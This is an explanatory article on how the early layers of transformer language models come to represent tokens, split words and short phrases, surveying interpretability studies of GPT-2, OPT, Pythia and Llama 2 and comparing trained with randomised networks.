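# What next-token prediction teaches the early layers of transformer language models

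## Tokens, layers and the training loss

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text passes through a stack of layers, a dozen in small research models and 96 in GPT-3, and the model computes its prediction from the last layer's output. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work inside, have found units in the first few layers that each respond to something fairly narrow, such as one particular token, a word that spans several tokens, a short run of tokens, or a position in the text.

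These units develop during training without anyone designing them, and training scores the model only on the probabilities it gives for the next token. The units may reassemble words that the tokenizer split, make the next-token predictions that need the least computation, or prepare information for computation elsewhere in the network. All three explanations can be partly true, so the question is how much each explains, and for which units.

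### How a tokeniser cuts words

A tokeniser is the procedure that cuts text into tokens, and it is fixed before training begins. Many current tokenisers are based on byte pair encoding, which was originally a compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for splitting words, because translation systems of the time had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle a word outside it. Splitting all text into single characters would have solved that problem but made sequences much longer.

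The procedure starts with every word spelled out in characters, plus a marker for the end of the word. It counts all adjacent pairs of symbols within the words of a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Each merge adds one symbol, so the final vocabulary size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges.

The toy corpus in Sennrich and colleagues' code contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times and merges first. Then "es" merges with "t", and "est" with the end marker. After ten merges, "newest" is a single symbol, while "widest" is still in three pieces, "wi", "d" and "est". The two words have the same grammatical form but are split differently because "newest" occurs six times and "widest" only three.

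Frequent character sequences are sometimes real units of language, like "est", but often they are not. Sennrich and colleagues acknowledged that some of their splits produce parts with no independent translation. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that much interpretability research still uses because it is small and open, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokeniser splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", and "Aliens" into "Al" and "iens", though the shared ending has no meaning. Different tokenisers can also split the same word differently. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which is "Liber" plus "tarian" for GPT-2 but "Libert" plus "arian" for a model in earlier research.

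### One word on its way through the network

Take the text "The Libertarian candidate" and suppose that the tokeniser produces "The", "Libert", "arian" and "candidate". The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position:

$$x_i = e_{t_i} + p_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $e$ is its embedding, and $p_i$ is the position vector. At this point the vector for "arian" contains no information about "Libert". It would be the same after any other token, as long as "arian" was still the third token in the text.

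From here on, the vector at each position is a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, known as the MLP. Each block computes an output from the total and adds it back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because whatever one block adds stays available to all later blocks unless one of them cancels it.

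Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads, and each head computes, for position $i$, a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it:

$$\mathrm{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one and depend on how well the vector at $i$ matches the vector at $j$. The matrix $W$ determines what the head copies from one position to another. Kamoda and colleagues used GPT-2's weights to work out which tokens match in the first layer, without running the model. When "tarian" is the current token, "Liber" gets the highest token-match score of the whole vocabulary in head 4. Other terms in the calculation depend only on position and favour nearby tokens. Together, the token match and the preference for nearby tokens let the head retrieve the first half of "Libertarian".

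The MLP then processes each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w_u^{\mathrm{in}})\, w_u^{\mathrm{out}}$$

Each neuron $u$ compares the stream with an input pattern $w_u^{\mathrm{in}}$, passes the match through a non-linear function $g$, and adds its output vector $w_u^{\mathrm{out}}$ to the stream in proportion to the result. The non-linearity lets a neuron detect a combination. With suitable weights, a neuron stays near zero when the stream holds only "Libert" or only "arian" but fires when it holds both. Researchers have found neurons that respond to split words in this way.

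After the last layer, an output matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. A model with no layers has only the embedding and the unembedding. It can use only the current token to predict the next one, so the best it can learn, as Elhage and colleagues show, is bigram statistics, which describe how often one token follows another. These statistics already capture many patterns, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

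Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so at "Libert" the first layer can use only "The" and "Libert". The model has to predict "arian" there, and the vector at that position doesn't change when "arian" is added. A representation of the whole word can therefore form only at its last token.

At "arian", the first layer's heads can attend to all the pieces, but they can read only raw embeddings. They can pick up that "Libert" was one place back, but not the result of any processing there, because none has happened yet. The first layer therefore cannot perform some computations. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, which requires an earlier layer to have marked each position with the token before it. In the small attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads developed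 only in those with at least two layers.

The first layer also uses information from beyond the neighbouring token, because some of its heads spread their attention widely. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) shows that several of these heads in GPT-2 Small together supply something close to a linear summary of the surrounding text. The paper's method used the model's weights and a single sample text to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to high-level properties of the context.

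### The loss, and how it reaches an early layer

Training needs a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For language models this is the cross-entropy loss, summed over positions:

$$L = \sum_i L_i, \qquad L_i = -\log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

If the model gives "arian" a probability of 0.5 after "Libert", the loss at that position is 0.69. If the probability is 0.05, the loss is 3.0. The formula has no term for words, grammar or meaning, or for what any layer before the last should represent.

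Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter $L$, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. To see what this does to an early layer, let $r_i$ stand for the residual stream at position $i$ after, say, the first layer. A change in $r_i$ can affect the loss at its own position and at later ones, but never at earlier ones:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial r_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial r_i}$$

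The term $\partial L_i / \partial r_i$ is the direct training signal. At "arian", it comes from the prediction of "candidate" and passes back through all the layers above to $r_i$. The sum over $j$ comes from later positions whose attention heads attend to "arian". If the text mentions taxes twenty tokens later, and a head there uses the word "Libertarian" to help predict that, the loss at that position also adjusts what the first layer computes at "arian".

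Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, arrange these signals in a triangular table, with the position of the computation on one side and the position of the loss on the other. The direct signals lie on the diagonal. Only the off-diagonal signals can lead to pre-caching, in which the model computes a feature at one position because predictions at later positions will use it. The features best suited to the immediate prediction may also happen to be useful at later positions, and Wu and colleagues call such features breadcrumbs. They distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs with myopic training, which blocks the off-diagonal signals but leaves attention in place.

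Saying that a first-layer feature helps "later" causes confusion, because it can mean later layers at the same position or later positions. Helping later layers at the same position is part of the direct training signal, however many layers that signal passes back through, and myopic training preserves it.

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that training builds because it helps at one position will also appear at others where it doesn't help. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) treats this effect as a separate part of the gradient.

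### Three claims about why a feature exists

A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, whether in a single neuron or as a direction in the residual stream. The three accounts are claims about what in the training set-up made gradient descent produce these features.

According to the repair account, a "Libertarian" neuron exists because the tokeniser split the word in two and the rest of the network does better with a single representation of it. Reassembling the pieces is usually called detokenisation. If the tokeniser had kept the word whole, its embedding could have carried the meaning from the start. The account predicts that early features cluster on words the tokeniser splits, fire on the last piece, and move or disappear when the model is retrained with a different tokeniser. It explains little about a neuron that responds to one unsplit token. Names such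 as "Peter Jackson" are a borderline case, since a tokeniser that never merges across a word boundary splits them too.

One explanation for early-layer features is that they reduce the training loss in the easiest way, by using the last one or two tokens to predict the next. One layer is enough to do this. If the explanation is right, an early feature's output should raise the probability of whatever usually follows its trigger, whether the trigger is a word, part of a word or two adjacent words that don't form a unit of meaning. The features should form early in training. The same kind of features should form with a different tokeniser, though the particular sequences would differ. They should also form under myopic training, because the loss on the next token is enough to produce them.

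According to the preparation account, training produces the feature because a later computation uses it. The feature may do little or nothing by itself to predict the next token, but removing it should impair the computations that depend on it. If the feature developed because it is useful at later positions, it should weaken under myopic training. If it developed because it is useful to later layers, myopic training should not weaken it, but it should not develop in a single-layer model.

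These claims overlap. Reassembling a word prepares it for the layers above, and the repair account adds only that this was necessary because the tokeniser had split the word. A neuron that fires on "Libertarian" might also raise the probability of "candidate" directly, and an attention head fifty tokens later might read its output. The accounts differ on what would have happened under different training.

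### Four instruments, and what they leave open

Much of the evidence comes from methods that examine a trained model. Probing trains a small classifier to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. Ferrando and colleagues stress its main weakness, which is that an accurate probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. A probe can also learn the task by itself, so researchers compare it with one trained on randomised labels.

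The logit lens applies the model's final output layer to an intermediate layer to show which next tokens are already likely there. It is well suited to testing whether early layers learn predictions that take little computation, but finding no plausible predictions in a layer is weak evidence that the layer has learned none. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that layers may represent the same feature in different ways.

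Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another and records what changes. In an illustration from Ferrando and colleagues, the model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy", but switches to "France" when an activation is copied in from a run on "Paris is in". Patching provides causal evidence, which probing cannot. Its results can mislead, though, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the change, and crude replacements such as zeros can put the model into states that never occur in normal use.

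A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers use it because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while the dictionary's features tend to be easier to interpret.

All four describe what the trained model represents and how it uses those representations, but they don't explain where a feature came from. Rofin and colleagues distinguish a teleological view, which explains a feature by its role in the trained network, from a developmental view, which traces the gradients that produced it. Breadcrumbs show how the two can differ. Patching might show conclusively that a prediction at position 50 depends on a feature at position 3, even though the loss at position 50 played no part in forming that feature.

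Features can also change function during training. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions when all other weights, except the embedding, output and normalisation parameters, are set to zero. Most of the weights they found were in MLPs, with the largest share in the first layer. In Pythia 1B, a research model with about a billion parameters, they estimated that 500,000 weights could match bigram predictions with a correlation of 0.949 after about 4,000 training steps, but only 0.919 at the end of training. They suggest that one possible explanation is that training partly "exapted" the weights, a term evolutionary biologists use when a trait that arose for one purpose later serves another. If so, someone who examined only the final model would see those weights contributing to subtler predictions and could easily conclude,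 wrongly, that they had formed for that purpose.

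## What the first layers have been found to contain

Researchers did most of the cataloguing of early-layer neurons between 2022 and 2024, on four groups of models. Anthropic trained one group specifically for this purpose. The other three were openly available: GPT-2, Meta's OPT models (125 million to 66 billion parameters), and Pythia (70 million to 6.9 billion). All are old by 2026 standards, and later work has mostly re-examined the same models or others of moderate size.

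### Neurons for single tokens

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched OPT models for token detectors, neurons that fire if and only if the current token belongs to a small set. OPT's neurons use the ReLU function, which turns every negative input into exactly zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off at each position, and active neurons can be counted without choosing a threshold.

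The researchers ran more than five million tokens of text through the models, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, mathematics problems and code. They selected neurons for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of the activations, and each of those tokens activated the neuron at least 95% of the times it appeared. This excludes a neuron that fires on "school" only in some contexts, or one that fires on "school" and a hundred other tokens.

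In the 66B model, 5,351 neurons qualify as token detectors. Each layer has more than 35,000 neurons, so the detectors from all layers together would fill less than a sixth of one layer. They cover over 10,000 tokens because most detectors respond to several forms of one word. One fires on "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling", and another on "he", "him" and "himself". No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, and most tokens with a detector in one layer have none in earlier layers. Larger models have more detectors. Models of 13B and above have many in the first layer, whereas in smaller models the number rises over the early layers and then falls.

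Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found similar neurons in GPT-2. They wrote several hundred automated tests, each of which gave every token in a text a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit. They then measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activation $v$ the label $y$ explained:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

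Here $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with a positive label. The score is 1 if the neuron has one fixed value on the positively labelled tokens and another on all the rest, and 0 if the label makes no difference. The most common type they found was the unigram neuron, which fires when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most of these were in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fired most strongly on the letter by itself and more weakly on tokens beginning with it.

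The embedding already identifies the token, so it is not obvious why a network should need such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the embedding can't hold all the relevant information about a token, and that the neurons extend it. Another reason may be that tokenisers often have several tokens for the same word. GPT-2 has four for a common word such as "on", depending on whether it is capitalised and whether a space precedes it. A neuron that responds to every form of "school" groups these forms together, which is a kind of repair even though the tokeniser never split the word. The repair account can therefore explain some single-token neurons, but not those that respond to only one form.

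Voita and colleagues also examined what the detectors add to the residual stream. They multiplied each detector's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives positive scores to tokens the neuron makes more likely and negative scores to those it makes less likely. The "weather" detector raises "patterns" and "conditions", and the "title" detector raises "holder", all plausible next tokens. More surprisingly, the most strongly suppressed tokens often included the neuron's own triggers. Over 80% of the detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens they detect. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes information about the current token, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that later additions to the stream gradually buried it.

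This might lower the loss because words seldom repeat immediately. GPT-2, for example, uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a token's embedding, if left in the stream, tends to raise the predicted probability of that same token coming next. Cancelling the embedding would prevent this mistake. Both effects are consistent with the idea that early layers learn the predictions that require the least computation. However, the scores capture only a neuron's direct effect on the output, and an early neuron also influences every layer above it.

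### Neurons for split words and phrases

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced the term detokenisation for what they saw in the early layers of Anthropic's models. Most neurons they had examined in ordinary transformers seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and they had made almost no progress with the early ones. They therefore trained models with a different activation function:

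$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax makes the neurons in a layer compete. Inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. A feature concentrated in a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This makes training more likely to give each feature its own neuron.

In the models with 16 to 64 layers, one early neuron fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending", which the tokeniser splits into "Trend" and "ing". Another responds to "Libertarian". The tokeniser can also give the same token to things with different meanings, and some early neurons respond to such a token only in a particular context. Three separate neurons fire on "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of them fires on the English word. Others distinguish the character "<" in Python code from the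 same character in HTML or in chat logs.

Elhage and colleagues found these examples through open-ended exploration and did not claim to have been systematic. They also ran a blinded comparison of 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five model sizes. The raters, who were some of the paper's authors, spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking for one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of the SoLU neurons and 35% of the ordinary ones. In models with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues were more pessimistic about this measure because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to what else it responds to.

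In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "prime factors" and "social security", whose parts mean something different when they appear separately. They used probes limited to one or a few neurons. A neuron had to fire on the whole compound but not on either word paired with a different one. For each compound they found many neurons that did this almost perfectly.

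In a much larger body of text, however, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated sequences. One neuron in the second layer of the 70M model responds to "prime factors", but in a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a piece of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Looking only at those 20 would not have revealed the response to "prime factors".

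Several neurons together can identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security". Each also activates on many other word pairs, sometimes at 2, but no other pair activates more than one of the three. Their activations add up to 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one Pythia layer that work roughly like this. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data.

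Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It suits n-grams because only one pair of tokens can end at each position, so two pair features never need to be active at once. Some form of sharing is also unavoidable if the network is to represent many pairs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and a layer has only thousands of neurons. In an idealised version of superposition, the neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases, so that they stay inactive unless several inputs activate them together. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all the Pythia models they examined, and it was far stronger in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

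Pythia's first MLP can't contain neurons that respond to combinations of tokens, such as compound words. The attention block and the MLP run in parallel in these models, so the first MLP reads the embedding without any information from earlier tokens. The compound-word examples in Pythia 1B come from the second, third and fourth layers. GPT-2's first MLP runs after its attention block and can use information from earlier tokens, so results about "the first layer" don't transfer directly from one family to the other.

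In OPT, Voita and colleagues found neurons that detect three-token sequences, using a looser version of their test that allowed each neuron up to 50 sequences. Larger models have more of these neurons, and the number of sequences covered jumps at 30B. Voita and colleagues interpret the pattern in OPT as simple features having their own neurons, which seems at odds with Pythia, where many features share neurons. Size may explain part of the difference, since a large model has more neurons available for individual features. The amount of text may also explain part of it, since Voita and colleagues used about five million tokens for these tests, while the Pythia study plotted its neurons' responses over 300 million, enough to reveal much rarer triggers.

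### Silent neurons and neurons that respond to context

Many neurons in the lower half of OPT never fired on a collection of more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the 66B model, over 70% were dead in this sense, whereas the upper half of the network had no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with simple features, and that these are few enough for a large model to give many of them their own neurons. They acknowledge that some of the silent neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data, such as an uncommon surname.

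Training may also have disabled some of the dead neurons. ReLU passes no gradient back while its output is zero, so a neuron that stops firing during training may never recover. This alone wouldn't explain why dead neurons appear only in the lower half of the layers. The 350M model has none, and it is also the only one that normalises the residual stream after each block instead of before, which suggests that the placement of normalisation strongly affects how many neurons are dead.

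GPT-2 and Pythia also have neurons that fire most of the time, which Gurnee and colleagues found mainly in the first quarter of the network. Each neuron's output vector points almost opposite to its input pattern, so when the neuron fires it tends to reduce whatever it responds to. These neurons differ from one training run to the next, and Gurnee and colleagues list them among the results they can't explain.

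Other GPT-2 neurons respond to the previous token, such as a comma, instead of the current one. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, these are most common in layers 4 to 6, counting from zero. Neurons that respond to position in the text, whatever the tokens are, cluster in layers 0 to 2.

The first layer processes broader context as well as tokens and short sequences, as the context-sensitive neurons in GPT-2 Small show. The online post *positional kernels of attention heads* describes the summary these neurons receive as a "bag of words", because it records which words occur nearby but not their order. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* tested the approximation behind this result on 66 heads. The reconstructed attention patterns typically differed from the real ones by about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

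A single layer can also use such features. In a one-layer SoLU model, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that fires on text in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. The neuron raises the probability of tokens with mixed capitals and lowers that of common English words. Because there are no layers above it, it can only affect the output directly, so its interpretation is more secure than that of the OPT detectors. It helps predict the next token, though it plays no part in repairing words.

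### Which neurons recur across training runs

If two models that differ only in their random starting weights develop the same neuron, it is unlikely to be an accident. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons in five versions of GPT-2 Medium. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. They averaged the four correlations and subtracted a baseline, obtained by repeating the comparison after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5, though they note that no threshold has a principled justification.

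Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, passed the test for recurring across training runs. The share was similar in Pythia 160M, at 1.26%, but higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.16%. Features could still recur far more often than neurons do, because another training run might represent "social security" with a different set of three neurons, and comparing neurons one at a time would not reveal the match.

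The universal neurons tend to have strongly negative biases and to fire rarely but strongly. Unigram neurons are the largest group, and many have near-duplicates in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues found very few duplicates with the same weights, which fits two explanations better than the idea that the duplicates are left over from an earlier stage of training. The neurons may share a common trigger but respond to different rare ones, or each may detect the same thing with its own errors, so that together they are more reliable.

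The GPT-2 study also found that neurons whose output vectors strongly raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years, become common only after about the network's halfway point. This fits poorly with the account that early layers learn the predictions that take the least computation. However, an early neuron can improve the prediction indirectly, by changing what later layers do, and this measure would not detect that.

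*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and their number increased steadily, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of them remained universal at later stages. Removing them significantly increased the loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionately large effect on the model's output. The network therefore relies on these neurons, but this result doesn't show whether they help by predicting the next token directly or by providing information to later layers, since a first-layer neuron can do both.

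### Features in an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models. One example feature, from the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, has its strongest activations all on "Security". Another feature, from layer 8 of 32 (counting from zero), fires on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic bodies.

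Heap and colleagues measured how closely each feature is tied to particular tokens by calculating the entropy of its activation across tokens, using the examples that activated it most. A feature that fires only on "Security" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of two bits. In trained models, average entropy rises with depth, so the most token-specific features are in the early layers, as the neuron studies would suggest.

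But they also trained autoencoders on networks with random weights. In one version, they replaced all of a trained Pythia model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they did this but kept the trained embedding and unembedding. The third version was the model before its first training step. As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

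For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The same model then received further examples with certain tokens marked, and judged from the description whether the marking was correct. A score of 0.5 means the description was no better than guessing, and 1 means it was perfect.

In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control was close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. Features from the randomised networks look much like ordinary early-layer features. One fires on "Pul", as in "Pulitzer", another on "papers" and another on "Christian".

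A random network can produce such features because each token still has its own embedding, and a fixed random matrix always maps the same embedding to the same new vector. Suppose that an activation $x$ is a sum of a few features, with strengths $z$ and directions given by the columns of a matrix $D$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$x = Dz + \text{noise} \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$$

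The result is still a sum of a few features, with the same strengths but different directions. In experiments on artificial data, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks can also make activations look sparser than the input, but they did not determine which effect matters more in real transformers.

The trained and random networks did differ in entropy. In the random networks it stayed low, so features stayed tied to particular tokens even in later layers. Only trained networks had features that fired on a wide range of tokens and still matched their descriptions. This makes the result especially troublesome for research on early layers, because random networks also produce features for single tokens.

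Two studies in 2026 pursued the question further, but in later layers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but made parts of the autoencoder random. They studied layers 12 and 19 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. Autoencoders with random components scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a benchmark of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, although these three accounted for 71% of the variance.

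Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Those that almost never reappeared were mostly tied to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for the stable features. Removing unstable features had much less effect on the next-token loss than removing stable ones, even with four times as many removed to make up for how rarely they fire. But some stable features also respond to single words, so a simple feature isn't necessarily an artefact.

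### Which findings the comparison weakens

The results from untrained networks most weaken claims about early-layer autoencoder features that fire on one token. Such a feature may be real and useful, but neither its existence nor a good description of it is evidence that training built it. The same applies to a probe that only recovers the current token, and to a quick rating based on a neuron's strongest activations. The "die" neurons are stronger evidence of training because their activation depends on the language of the surrounding text as well as on the token.

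The evidence for the OPT detectors is stronger. A ReLU neuron with random weights and no bias fires on roughly half of its inputs, so it would fail the 95% tests. Over 80% of the detectors' output vectors point away from their triggers, compared with about half expected for random vectors.

The evidence for the compound-word neurons is more mixed. Random attention also carries some information about the previous token, and a search through thousands of neurons may turn up a few that fit a given phrase by chance. The large weights and negative biases are better evidence. All layers start from similar random values, so the first quarter of the network would not differ so sharply from the rest without training. Neurons that recur across training runs are also hard to attribute to chance, because each run starts from different random weights and the baseline accounts for coincidental matches.

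Removing a neuron and measuring the change in loss provides evidence that an untrained network can't reproduce, because its predictions are already so poor that the removal can hardly make them worse. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the 2025 GPT-2 results, at least for universal neurons as a group. But the causal-editing scores of random autoencoders show that an intervention is not enough by itself. The damage should also be specific to what the feature is supposed to represent. In their Pythia study, Gurnee and colleagues tested this on neurons that respond to the general context. Removing one French neuron from the 70M model raised the loss on French text by 8% and left other text almost unaffected, though in the 6.9B model the increase was only 0.2%. The test is harder to apply to phrases such as "social security", because each of the neurons involved also responds to many other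 sequences, and removing it would disturb them all.

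## The case that early layers rebuild words from tokens

Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, has a tokeniser that splits "northeastern" into the tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) compares such words to idioms. The meaning of "patrolling" doesn't follow from "pat" and "rolling", just as the meaning of "break a leg" doesn't follow from its words. The model therefore has to store what each such sequence of tokens means.

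The repair account starts from the fact that a token such as the "he" in "northeastern" has the same embedding in every word that contains it. That embedding therefore can't store anything specific to "northeastern". Some layer has to combine the tokens, and the earlier it does, the more layers can use the result. Without this step, the rest of the network would have to handle each way of splitting a word separately.

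### A yardstick for recovered words

To tell whether a model has recovered a word, researchers need to know what the recovered word should look like inside the network. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, solved this by taking English words that the tokeniser keeps whole and splitting them artificially. Llama 2 7B, the version with seven billion parameters, then processes "poor" twice, once as a single token and once as "po" followed by "or". If it recovers the word from its pieces, the residual stream at "or" should come to resemble the stream at the unsplit "poor". They call this resemblance canonicity and measure it as the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

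$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(r^{(30)}_{\text{last piece}},\; r^{(30)}_{\text{whole word}}\right)$$

Here $r^{(30)}$ is the residual stream after layer 30. Layers are numbered from zero, so this is the second-to-last of 32 layers, and "layer 1" below means the second layer. They avoided the last layer because it reshapes the stream to predict the next token.

The split "po" + "or" has a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" + "or" has only 0.48, which in practice is close to the bottom of the scale. At the end of a badly recovered word, the residual stream has an average similarity of about 0.43 to a different word that ends in the same token.

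Failed splits also change what the model predicts. After "ad" + "vanced", it predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the unsplit word. After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, it predicts "ights" after "show" + "n" and "ation" after "media" + "n". The first piece is a complete word in these three failed splits, which may cause the failure, though splits such as "cr" + "ied" also fail.

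### How "po" and "or" become "poor"

Busigin and Pinter paired each well-recovered split with a badly recovered one that shares a token with it. For example, "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" share their last token. The model starts with the same embedding at "or" in both cases, so any difference in outcome must come from the first token, through attention. They collected 6,409 such pairs, in which the two splits differ in canonicity by at least 0.30.

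They used activation patching to find where the information arrives. While the model processed "err" + "or", they replaced the output of layer 1's attention block at "or" with the output from "po" + "or", then let the model continue as normal. The first position still held "err". At layer 30 they compared the result with the unsplit "poor" and calculated how much of the difference between the two runs the patch made up:

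$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{err+or}}}{c_{\text{po+or}} - c_{\text{err+or}}}$$

Each $c$ is a similarity to "poor". The average similarity over the pairs was 0.44 without the patch, 0.69 with it, and 0.91 in the run that supplied the vector. Patching one vector in the second layer closed 53% of the gap between 0.44 and 0.91. Patching the first layer had no effect, although its heads could already read the embedding of "po", and patching attention in later layers had little effect. Patching in attention outputs from unrelated words closed only 8% of the gap.

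To isolate the MLP, they used another 6,254 pairs that share their first token, such as "fo" + "lder" (canonicity 0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). Because attention reads the same first token in both runs, its layer-1 outputs at the last piece are almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Patching these outputs closes just 1% of the gap, as expected when they differ so little, while patching the layer-1 MLP output closes 53%. Attention cannot be transmitting a general signal that the pieces form a word, because nearly the same attention output leads to success in one run and failure in the other.

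Busigin and Pinter conclude that recovery has two stages. Attention brings information about "po" to the position of "or", and the MLP combines it with what is already there. The evidence for the MLP stage is less clean, because the MLP output at "lder" would contain information about "lder" even if the MLP combined nothing, and that information alone might move "fo" + "od" towards "folder". MLP outputs from unrelated words closed 12% of the gap, but a stricter control would use a word that ends in "lder" and doesn't begin with "fo".

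Removing the layer-1 MLP's output lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78 for words that the model normally recovers well, which is separate evidence that this MLP matters. Removing the layer-0 MLP's output lowers canonicity about as much, while removing an MLP's output after layer 3 has little effect. A score of 0.78 is still far above that of "err" + "or", so other parts of the network evidently help combine the tokens.

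They also multiplied the layer-1 MLP's output at the last piece by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, the normal strength, and then declined. The same scaling at the first piece had almost no effect. They take the lack of a sudden jump as evidence that the MLP doesn't retrieve the word from a store, though whether smooth scaling can show that is debatable.

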